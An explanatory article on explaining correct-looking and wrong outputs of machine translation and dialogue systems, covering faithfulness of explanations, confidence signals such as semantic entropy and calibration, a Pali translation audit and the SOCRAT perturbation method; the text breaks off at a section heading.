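# Explaining correct-looking and wrong outputs in machine translation and dialogue systems

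## What there is to explain in a translation or a reply

Machine translation systems turn a text in one language, the source, into another language. Dialogue systems reply to what a person has typed or said. Both produce their output (the translation or reply for a given input) using a neural network with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from those numbers. Explaining an output means finding out why the system produced it. Knowing the cause of a wrong output gives people a better chance of fixing it. A correct-looking output can need explaining too, because the system may have relied on a cue that will fail on other inputs.

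Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, give examples of a well-founded output and a badly founded one. They had several translators, human and machine, put the sentence "Students said they looked forward to his class" into German, and varied the English to see which German words depended on which English ones. The dependencies fell into groups that mostly matched the two phrases of the sentence, so the translations drew on nearly all of it. They also trained a small dialogue system on about 14 million exchanges from film subtitles. To "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" it replied "I don't know". The reply reads well, but hardly anything in the question affected it except "What" and "you", and they concluded that the system had probably memorised a link between question words and stock replies.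 If so, it might give the same answer to a question about the time of the next train.

The evidence for this is modest, consisting of 50 altered versions of one question, put to a system that its makers called mediocre. Their paper still closes by suggesting that such methods could improve existing systems "by questioning seemingly correct predictions and explaining those that are not". Explaining wrong predictions is familiar error analysis, but questioning seemingly correct ones means examining outputs that nobody has complained about.

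### How a model writes an output

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It writes one token at a time. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens it has already written; the system picks one token on the basis of those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, write the probability of a whole output y for an input x as the product of the steps:

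P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For example, if someone offers a cocktail, a model might give "No" a probability of 0.4 as the first token (the numbers here are invented). Given "No", it gives "thanks" 0.5, and given "No thanks", it gives 0.9 to a special token that ends the reply. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the system had picked "Yes" first, "please" would have become likely as the second token. The product measures how well the text fits what the model learned in training, and no step checks whether the finished text is true or is a good translation.

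Until a few years ago, the usual design for both tasks was the encoder-decoder model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researchers' guide to language models, describes it as a design for tasks such as translation, where input and output are distinct sequences. The encoder processes the whole source, and each source token can draw on the tokens on either side of it. The decoder writes the output. Today's general language models are mostly decoder-only. They hold the input and output in a single sequence, and each token can draw only on what came before it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, point out that the field made this switch without a rigorous comparison. In their tests, on models of up to about 8 billion parameters, encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks after instruction tuning.

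Translation has also shifted to large language models. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest between systems, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that most of that year's 36 entries used such models. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google.

In an encoder-decoder system, the source is processed in one part of the network and the words already written in another. In a decoder-only model, the instruction, any worked examples, the source and the output so far form one sequence, and any of them may have produced the word being explained. Language models also bring new kinds of failure. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a set of test cases for models that refuse to translate or write more than the translation. The output also may not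 come from a single run. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) use a language model and a refinement prompt to generate a pool of candidate translations, which language models then compare in pairs and vote on to choose a winner. An explanation of that translation has to cover both why the model generated it and why the judging models chose it over the other candidates.

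### Right output, true explanation, good reason

Someone with an output and an explanation of it has three separate things to find out:

- Is the output right?
- Is the explanation faithful, that is, true of how the model produced the output?
- Is the reason that it reveals a good one?

An invented example shows that a correct translation can come with a plausible but false explanation. A system translates "The bank was steep, so we stayed in the boat" into German as "Das Ufer war steil, also blieben wir im Boot". The translation is right, because "Ufer" is the bank of a river, while a bank that keeps money is "Bank". The accompanying explanation highlights "boat" as the word that led to "Ufer". Most readers would accept this, because they would have used the same clue. But when an engineer changes "boat" to "car" and "steep" to "closed", the system still writes "Ufer", so the highlighting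 was false. In fact, the developers trained the system mostly on river guides, and it translates every "bank" as "Ufer". This second explanation is faithful, and it reveals a bad reason for the correct translation, since the system will also write "Ufer" for a bank that keeps money.

An output can also be wrong even though the system relied on a sensible clue. A better system might translate "bank" as "Ufer" (riverbank) in "The bank closed early because of the flood", and a faithful explanation might show that it relied on "flood". Fixing the first system requires different training data, but the second perhaps only needs the previous sentence as input.

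It can be hard to judge whether an output is right. The usual standard is a reference, a translation or reply written by a person, but Kocmi and colleagues found the human translations in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Automatic scores can also mislead. The entry Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human evaluators placed it considerably below the best systems.

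The most important distinction for the explanation itself is between plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on how researchers evaluate explanations, draws this distinction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

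People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation is useful does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Although every highlight would misrepresent the model, users would do better with them because the nicer-looking ones go with correct outputs.

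What remains is to test the explanation against the model's behaviour, and here researchers lean on assumptions that they seldom state. Jacovi and Goldberg find three:

- two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, and the reverse;
- a model that treats similar inputs alike reasons alike about them, and the reverse;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

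They do not vouch for these, and the last one fails easily. Suppose that a translation system takes either "steep" or "boat" as sufficient evidence for "Ufer". Removing either word alone leaves the translation unchanged, so a test that removes one word at a time would suggest that neither matters. Since any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness will probably never be achieved. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for a given model and task or even for a single input. A method that often misleads on other inputs may still be good enough for someone with one doubtful translation, who only needs it to work on that input.

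### Kinds of explanation

All of this concerns local explanation. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for explaining one decision rather than a model's whole logic. The survey covers explanations by input features, internal states and reasons given in words. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds the training data, so there are four places to look for the cause of "Ufer".

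Attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on a part of the output. Here, each English word gets a score. Some methods compute the scores from inside the network, while others make small changes to the input, called perturbations, and measure how the output changes. Attribution is the most direct link between output and input, but a high score for "bank" does not show how the model interpreted the word.

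An account of internal mechanism describes the model's internal states as it processes the sentence. An investigator might ask whether the state at "bank" already distinguishes the river sense from the money sense before the model produces the first German word. But a state can contain information that the model never uses, so finding it there is only part of an explanation.

The third place is the training data. The obvious experiment would be to remove one training example, train the model again and see whether the output changes, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, the influence of a training example z on the model's loss for an input x (its measure of error there) is

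I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(x) and ∇L(z) are the directions in which the parameters would have to move to change the loss on x and on z, and H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. An example matters to x if learning from it moved the parameters in a direction that also matters to x. The cost lies in H, which is enormous for a large model. Sun and colleagues describe a version that searches only the training examples nearest to the input and, with other economies, runs 80 times faster. They also describe hybrid methods, which first find the important part of the input and then the training examples that made it important. In the invented case a hybrid method would lead from "bank" to the river guides, and that is the kind of answer a developer can act on.

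Lastly, a system can explain its output in words, either afterwards or in a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Readers find this kind of explanation the easiest to follow, but it has the least guarantee of showing how the system produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a separate component trained on explanations written by people learns to write plausible ones, and nothing ensures that its text reflects the computation behind the output.

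### Why a text is harder to explain than a label

Much of this toolkit was developed for classification, where a model assigns an input to one of a few categories. If a model classifies a film review as positive or negative, for example, the explanation identifies the words that led to that result. To produce a translation or reply, a model chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step. With 30,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible ten-token sequences. Outputs also vary in length and complexity, so, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note, one has to decide which parts of the output to explain before deciding how to explain them.

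The choices also depend on each other. A German article depends on the gender of its noun, and "Ufer" takes "das" while "Bank" takes "die". In "Das Ufer war steil", the river meaning was therefore almost determined once the system had written "Das". An explanation of the token "Ufer" alone might find that "Das" had the most influence and the English source had little. That explanation would be faithful, but it would miss the decision, which was largely made one token earlier.

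Tuan and colleagues warn that if each step is treated as a separate classification, a token may seem the most affected by a change to the input merely because its probability was large to begin with. In an invented example, removing a source word lowers one output token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and another's from 0.01 to 0.001. The first probability drops by a much larger amount, even though the second token is now ten times less likely. Their method compares relative changes in probability.

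An input can also have more than one acceptable output. "Die Böschung war steil" would also be acceptable for a steep bank. The question "why did it write 'Ufer'?" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't name an alternative. Why "Ufer" and not "Bank" is a question about the meaning of the sentence, while why "Ufer" and not "Böschung" is about word choice, and the words that influenced the output may well differ between the two. An answer to a question that names the alternative is called a contrastive explanation.

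### Why a reply is harder than a translation

Hu, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Translation vs. Dialogue*, trained the same encoder-decoder design on translation and dialogue. They first compared texts written by people. For translation, they used test sets with four human translations of each Chinese sentence, and for dialogue, they asked four doctoral students to reply to 300 messages. They scored each person's text against the others' with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale up to 100. The translations scored 42.63 and the replies 8.59. Two competent people who answer the same message share very little wording, so comparing a reply with a single reference is a poor way to judge whether it is good.

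Hu and colleagues found that the models also differed in attention, the weights that set how much each input word feeds into the next output word. In translation, each output word drew mainly on one source word of similar meaning, while in dialogue all the words of a reply drew weakly on about the same few words of the message. Their measure of how much attention varies between output words, which is zero when every output word has the same pattern, was 1.202 for translation and 0.036 for dialogue. The dialogue model's predictions were also less certain, especially about when to end the reply. There the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary, reached 8, out of a maximum of about 10.3 for their vocabulary of 30,000.

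These models were small recurrent networks of a kind that nobody would deploy now, and researchers dispute whether attention shows what a model relies on, so the models' figures may not apply to current systems. The disagreement between people does not depend on the model, and neither does the lack of correspondence between words, which is inherent in conversation. Tuan and colleagues give the exchange "How are you today?" and "Good. Thank you for asking." The word "Good" answers the question without translating any word in it.

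The same pattern of influence can therefore point to an error in a translation and be harmless in a reply. A translation should depend on nearly every word of its source, so a content word without influence is enough to suggest a problem. A reply may properly depend on only two or three words, and the investigator has to judge whether they were the right ones. In "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" the words that carry the point are "doesn't matter", and the subtitle system's reply barely depended on them. It means little that the reply looks correct, because some replies would pass as an answer to most questions. Hu and colleagues mention "I don't know" as a typical universal response of this kind, which dialogue models tend to produce when the search for a likely reply is widened.

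## Choosing which outputs to question when the model is confident

A system in daily use produces far more outputs than anyone can examine, and a wrong one may read as well as the rest. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found fluent but wrong translations in MGSM, a popular set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. The German version of a question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts left out the "not": "Wie viele Mädchen sind bei den Pfadfinderinnen?" In other problems, rounding to the nearest dollar had become rounding up, "5 less" had become "5 times less", and Tuesday had become Thursday. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found similar mistakes in test questions that the commercial system DeepL had translated.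 A shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time in Danish, and feet became metres in Slovenian, which ruined the calculation.

Someone who reads only the translation has no reason to question any of these sentences, so an investigator needs another signal to decide which outputs to check. Each available signal misses certain errors.

### The probability of the text

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to its own output, because the system computes it anyway. Since that probability is a product over all the tokens, it shrinks as the text gets longer. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers often take the average of the logarithms of the token probabilities, which amounts to taking their geometric mean. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction and note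 that it has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. A third option is to look only at the least probable token. The three measures can disagree, as these invented translations show:

| Translation | Product | Geometric mean | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at 0.95, but "not" is missing | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twenty tokens at 0.95, nothing missing | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
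| Nine tokens at 0.98 and one at 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the long, complete translation a lower score than the short one that lost its "not". The geometric mean removes this penalty for length, but the third translation's mean of 0.87 looks unremarkable even though one of its words is doubtful. The lowest token probability identifies that word for the investigator to check.

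None of the three measures flags the first translation. Each probability is for a token the system wrote, and a missing word has no token. The omission would show only if the German "nicht" had been a strong candidate where it belonged, since the token written there instead would then have had a low probability. That token had a probability of 0.95, which left at most 0.05 for "nicht". *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes the general point that a model can be wrong even when it continues a text with low entropy and high confidence.

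A low probability can also be harmless. If a system gives "Ufer" a probability of 0.30 for the bank of a river, the rest may be on words for a financial bank, or it may be split among "Böschung" and other good words for a riverbank. If the system shows the alternatives, an investigator can tell which in seconds.

In dialogue, good replies normally have low probabilities. "Any plans for the weekend?" has hundreds of good answers, so a model that spreads its probability over them must give each one very little. Sorting replies by probability can even do harm, because stock replies such as "I don't know" would seem among the safest when they most deserve a second look.

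### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probability of being right matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a weather forecaster. A weak requirement is that the average forecast should match the overall share of rainy days. The strict requirement is that the forecast should match the share of rainy days at every probability the forecaster uses. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

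If a perfectly calibrated system gives each of 1,000 translations a 95% chance of being right, about 50 are wrong, but the investigator can't tell which ones from the scores because they are all the same. The probability a model assigns to a translation also differs from the probability that the translation is right. If one translation has a probability of 0.60, the remaining 0.40 is spread over all other wordings, many of which may also be right.

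Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, in which it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. The deployed model has been through both stages, so its probabilities are less trustworthy than those of the pretrained model. These measurements come from multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, so they are weak evidence about free text. A translation has no such list of answers, and for an open conversation it is not even clear what "right" would mean. Anyone who wants to rely on a system's probabilities for translation or dialogue would have to check them on that task, by having people judge a few hundred outputs and comparing each level of probability with the share of outputs at that level that are right.

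An investigator with time to read 50 outputs needs a score that ranks wrong outputs below right ones. The score doesn't need to be calibrated, so outputs scored 0.9 don't have to be right 90% of the time. Calibration becomes necessary when someone sets a threshold and promises that the outputs above it are safe.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues also give an argument for why confident errors are to be expected. Its first half concerns pretraining. They treat a model as a classifier that has to sort plausible texts into valid ones and errors, with half of the test texts of each kind, and they prove that

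err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, err_c is how often it misclassifies a text as valid or erroneous, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures poor calibration at a single threshold. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. A model that cannot recognise wrong birthdays will therefore also produce them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no mistakes.

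Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above 0.9.

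*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a proof that covers pretrained models under stated assumptions. Its claim about scoring is an argument from incentives, supported by a count of benchmarks. The researchers did not train a model under the other scoring rule to see whether it guessed less. In a talk with the same title, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps both the proof and the argument about scoring. According to this version, errors are unavoidable for one-off details but not for recurring regularities such as grammar.

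That contrast would explain why a wrong output can be so well written. Grammar recurs in every sentence of the training data, while a particular name, date or technical term may occur only once. The contrast also suggests being suspicious of such details even when the model is confident. The pressure to guess is probably even stronger in translation, because users expect a translation system to deliver a complete text, whereas a human translator can leave a query in the margin.

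### Asking the same model again

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked confident on its own, but their disagreement showed that the model was guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues turn such disagreement into a score. Counting different wordings would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Their method has three steps:

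1. Sample several answers to the same input, ten in most of their experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

The result is the semantic entropy. For an input x and groups of meaning c it is

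SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

If the system's probabilities are unavailable, P(c | x) can be estimated as the share of samples in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well.

Suppose someone asks a dialogue system when the last train leaves, and we sample ten replies. In this invented example, seven mean 23:10, two mean 22:50 and one means there is no train. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats. If all ten replies meant 23:10, it would be 0, even if each were worded differently. The entropy over those ten different wordings would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

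Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and simple mathematics. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of wordings and 0.698 for asking the model for the probability that its own answer was true. Grouping by meaning is therefore an improvement, though it still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order.

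The models date from 2023, and the researchers withheld the background passages supplied with some questions to provoke more errors, so the experiment tested what the models had retained from training. A translation system is given the source text, so its errors may differ in kind. The method should still carry over in principle. "Ufer" and "Böschung" would fall into one group and "Bank" into another, and if three samples out of ten omitted a "not", they would be grouped separately from the other seven.

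Entropy does not reveal errors that a model makes every time. The ten replies about the train would also have an entropy of 0 if 23:10 came from an old timetable. The translation system trained on river guides would write "Ufer" in all ten samples for a bank that keeps money. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulation, and they explicitly exclude errors that a model has learned consistently from bad data.

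The opposite failure is a high score for a harmless output. When one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the grouping step separated the two answers, and the score wrongly suggested a confabulation. This would happen constantly in open conversation, where ten replies to "Any plans for the weekend?" may have ten different meanings and all be fine. Grouping by meaning accounts for replies that differ only in wording, but not for good replies that differ in meaning.

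Farquhar and colleagues have a method for long texts that may help with dialogue. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The score reflects whether the answers agree about the fact, not whether the model would have mentioned it. It identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. An investigator could use this method on only the checkable statements in a reply.

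### Quality estimation

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation. The estimator reads the source and the translation, and is usually a different model from the translator, so it may detect errors that the translator missed. Some estimators only give a score. Others mark the words they classify as wrong, which is more useful for finding out why those words are wrong.

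Thellmann and colleagues measured how well automatic error marking works. Professional translators marked the errors in 225 of the DeepL translations, 25 in each of nine languages. The researchers then ran xCOMET-XXL, a model trained for quality estimation, and four general language models on the same texts. A human mark counted as found if an automatic mark overlapped it by at least 80% of the shorter mark's length. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the marked errors, xCOMET-XXL found 32%, and Mistral-Large found 17%. GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-4 each found fewer than 10%.

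These figures are probably too harsh on estimators used only as filters, because a filter only has to pick the right sentence, even if it marks the wrong words in it. The human standard is also uncertain, since each language had only one annotator and nobody knows how far two professionals would have agreed. But in the individual cases the researchers examined, even GPT-5.2 sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning. A filter would be most valuable for catching these errors, because anyone can see the crude ones.

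An estimator can also mark a translation as wrong when the fault is in the source. One English question had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation reproduced the error. Mistral-Large and LLaMA-4 marked passages linked to such faults more often than the human annotators did. Investigators should therefore check whether an error is already in the source before asking why the system made it.

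### Comparing with other translations: the Pali audit

When several people have translated the same text, the differences between their translations show how much variation is normal. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) used this to select machine translations for judgement. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 translated 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English. Each passage already had three respected English translations.

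They turned every English version into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For each passage they took the average of the three human versions as the centre and computed

drift = distance of the machine translation from the centre / average distance of the human translations from the centre

A drift of 1 means the machine translation lies about as far out as the human ones do. The researchers selected the 1,203 of 6,800 translations with a drift above 1.5. Three other language models then judged each one without being told which system had produced it, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

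The judges accepted most of the selected translations, 865, as valid variations. They found minor errors in 169 and major errors, which would materially mislead a reader, in another 169. One passage with a drift of 4.67 was merely terse, saying that a monk would "beg" where the human translators had him seek alms. Another, with a drift of only 2.48, had a serious error. The daughters of Māra, the tempter of the Buddha, offer to tie up the Buddha and bring him to their father, but in the machine translation they threaten to tie up their father.

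The share of major errors rose with drift, from 7.9% between 1.5 and 2 to 51.6% above 3. Metzger and colleagues conclude that drift predicts how severe an error is likely to be. Their breakdown by system, however, shows that the rise comes mostly from Grok 4.3:

| Drift | Major errors, all four systems | Grok 4.3 | Other three systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 | 57 of 726 (7.9%) | 28 of 219 (12.8%) | 29 of 507 (5.7%) |
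| 2 to 3 | 48 of 353 (13.6%) | 27 of 119 (22.7%) | 21 of 234 (9.0%) |
| Above 3 | 64 of 124 (51.6%) | 61 of 82 (74.4%) | 3 of 42 (7.1%) |

For the other three systems together, a translation with a drift above 3 was hardly more likely to contain a major error than one just above the threshold, although 42 translations are too few to be sure. Of Grok's 116 major errors, 48 were omissions or truncations. Losing a lot of text would move an embedding a long way, while a single wrong pronoun may move it very little. Drift seems good at finding gross failures, but its value is less certain for a system that rarely has them.

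In the main study, nobody judged the translations below the threshold, so they cannot be assumed to be valid. One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 300 translations from the whole range of drift. The 200 with a drift below 1.5 contained 3 major errors and 35 minor ones. At the same rate, all 5,597 translations below the threshold would contain about 84 major errors, half as many as the judges found in the whole selected group. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.5% to 4.3%, so the true number could be between about 30 and 240.

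The judges found only two thirds of the major errors and half of all the errors that one researcher had labelled in the 300 translations. They never accepted a major error as valid, and most disagreements were about whether something was a minor error or no error.

When no human translations exist, disagreement among systems is the signal to use, and the audit has some indirect evidence for it. In 150 passages, the judges saw a major error from at least one of the four systems. Only one system made such an error in 132 of these passages, two did in 17, three did in 1, and all four did in none. If the other systems had translated those passages correctly, comparing the four versions would have exposed nearly every major error. But 322 of the 600 translations of these passages were below the threshold and went unjudged. The figures also don't show how many harmless differences a reader would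 have to check to find each error, though the 865 valid variations suggest that there would be many.

### Evidence whose errors are independent of the model's

A check helps only when the system is wrong, so its value depends on whether it tends to fail on the same inputs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 translations are wrong and that a second system, used as a check, misses 40% of errors (the numbers are invented). If its misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, 20 errors remain. But if both systems were trained on the same river guides, and all 50 errors are money banks translated as "Ufer" (riverbank), the second system will miss all 50, and its agreement will make them look better supported than before.

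Token probabilities and repeated samples are the weakest evidence against a confident output, because both come from the model that made the error. They detect uncertainty, which a confident error does not show. A separate estimator or a second system is better the more its training differs from the model's, but outsiders can seldom check this. To limit overlap, Metzger and colleagues used judges from different companies than their translators, and they excluded Qwen models from translating because a Qwen model computed the drift. But another Qwen model was one of the judges, so the selection and the judging were not fully separate.

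The correct answer to a mathematics problem is more independent because it doesn't depend on any translation. Peter and colleagues used such answers to find the errors in MGSM. Whenever most of the strong models they tried failed on a translated question, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and checked whether the models could now solve it. This can reveal a dropped "not" that no reader of the German would have noticed. Someone can test a translated recipe, manual or timetable in the same way by following it and seeing whether it works.

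Tests of this sort can miss translation errors. Most models solved the problem in which Tuesday had become Thursday, because they could infer the intended day, and Peter and colleagues found that error only by reading. Thellmann and colleagues estimate that a translation error lowers the chance of a correct answer by 6 to 11 percentage points on questions that the model can solve in English, so most mistranslated questions would pass. The tests can also give false alarms, when something other than the translation lowers the score. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English on the original MGSM, but it regained about 10 of those points when Peter and colleagues corrected the program that extracted the answers, which had misread French number formats.

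Because every signal misses some errors, reviewers should spend part of their time reading outputs that no signal has selected. The Pali audit found major errors below the threshold only because it included 200 low-drift translations. A random sample of this kind also shows how much a filter is missing. Reviewers should know both languages, or be able to look up the facts if they are checking a reply, and they should judge each output before seeing the system's confidence.

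An investigator with a single suspicious output and no second system can still get evidence that does not depend on the model's confidence. One way is to measure how much the source contributed to each output token. A simpler way is to change the source and run the system again. If an English sentence gets the same German translation with and without "not", the model ignored the word, regardless of the probability it assigned to the translation.

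## Tracing an output to the input by changing the input

Removing "not" from a sentence and translating it again tests the effect of only that word. A full explanation must link each part of the output to the parts of the input that influenced it, which takes many changes and a way to summarise their effects. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola developed a method for this called SOCRAT (structured-output causal rationalizer). It needs only a system's outputs, so it works on a commercial service whose network is secret, and even on a human translator.

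### SOCRAT step by step

Take the dialogue system that replied "I don't know" to "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" SOCRAT traces the reply in four steps:

1. Generate similar inputs with a variational autoencoder. This neural network encodes the question as a point in a space of numbers, with a spread around it. It then decodes random points from that area into questions that resemble the original.
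2. Run the dialogue system on each variant and record the reply.
3. For each token of the original reply, fit a Bayesian logistic regression. It predicts whether the token appears in the new reply from which of the original input tokens the variant still contains.
4. Link every input token to every output token, weight each link by its score in the regression, and divide this graph into groups of strongly linked tokens.

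The regression has the form

P(yⱼ appears in ỹ | x̃) = σ(θ₁ⱼφ₁ + θ₂ⱼφ₂ + … + θₙⱼφₙ)

where x̃ is a variant of the input and ỹ is the system's output for it. φᵢ is 1 if the variant contains the i-th token of the original input and 0 if it does not, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the score θᵢⱼ is the amount by which input token i raises the log-odds of output token j when the other input tokens stay the same. The regression takes no account of word order or of what replaced a missing word.

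Some scores rest on more evidence than others. If only two variants lack "mean", there is little evidence of its effect. The Bayesian regression therefore starts with a rough guess for every score, called a prior, and uses the variants to adjust it and make it more precise. Each score gets an uncertainty interval, θᵢⱼ ± θ̂ᵢⱼ, which is narrow only if enough variants contain the token and enough lack it.

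A 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation has 400 scores, too many to read. SOCRAT therefore divides the tokens into groups, cutting as little total link weight as possible. It also assumes that a limited number of links are as strong as their intervals allow. Suppose two links both have a score of 1.0, but one has an interval of ±0.2 and the other ±2. Cutting the first link loses at most 1.2, while cutting the second could lose 3.0, so SOCRAT favors keeping the second link's tokens together. It lists the most self-contained groups first.

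### A worked example

Imagine 100 variants of the question, of which 50 contain "What" and 50 contain "matter". The system gives the reply "I don't know" to 50 of the 100. All the counts in this table are invented:

| Input word | Replies "I don't know" with the word | Without the word | Difference in log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What" | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 4.39 | 3.09 to 5.70 |
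| "matter" | 26 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 0.16 | −0.62 to 0.94 |

The log odds of the reply are ln(45/5) = 2.20 with "What" and ln(5/45) = −2.20 without it, a difference of 4.39. The same calculation gives 0.16 for "matter". The intervals come from the usual formula for comparing two proportions. SOCRAT's own intervals would differ slightly because of the prior.

The reply clearly depends on "What". It may not depend on "matter" at all, although the interval is also consistent with a modest effect, such as a difference of 0.94, which would make the odds about two and a half times as high. With only 20 variants and the same proportions, 9 of 10 and 1 of 10, the score for "What" would still be 4.39, but its interval would run from 1.47 to 7.32.

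Comparing one word at a time can give a high score to a word the system ignores. For example, if the autoencoder usually dropped "you" whenever it dropped "What", then "you" would also score high. SOCRAT therefore puts all the input tokens into one regression, which can separate the effects of the two words if enough variants contain one without the other.

### How SOCRAT did in tests

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested SOCRAT on a task where they knew the right answer. The system to explain was a pronunciation dictionary of about 130,000 words, with a word's letters as input and its sounds as output. They labelled by hand which letters produce which sounds in 100 entries, and checked whether SOCRAT recovered these links. Its error rate was only ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised alignment program trained on the whole dictionary. The variants in this test were real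 dictionary words within two letter changes of the original, so the result supports the regression and the grouping, but not the autoencoder.

For translation, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Microsoft's Azure service, an open-source neural system and a native German speaker, and had each translate 100 variants of every English sentence. On the sentence about the students, the group containing the subject ranked first for all three. The scores were higher for the human than for the machines. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say this may be because the human translated the near-identical sentences one after another and could stick to earlier choices, whereas the machines translated each sentence independently. The higher scores therefore may not mean that the human's translation was more coherent.

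Translation has no known correct explanations to check against, so they compared SOCRAT's groups with the neural system's attention weights. The two mostly agreed, though SOCRAT gave function words such as "to" and "for" weaker links. In one German output, the system wrote a placeholder for a word outside its vocabulary, and SOCRAT traced it to the input word "appeals". Because researchers dispute what attention shows, the agreement is only mild support for SOCRAT's explanations.

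The attention weights also matched SOCRAT's finding that the dialogue system's "I don't know" depended almost entirely on "What" and "you". The same paper applies SOCRAT to a misleading cue planted in training data and to gender stereotypes in French translations.

### LERG and the probability of a reply

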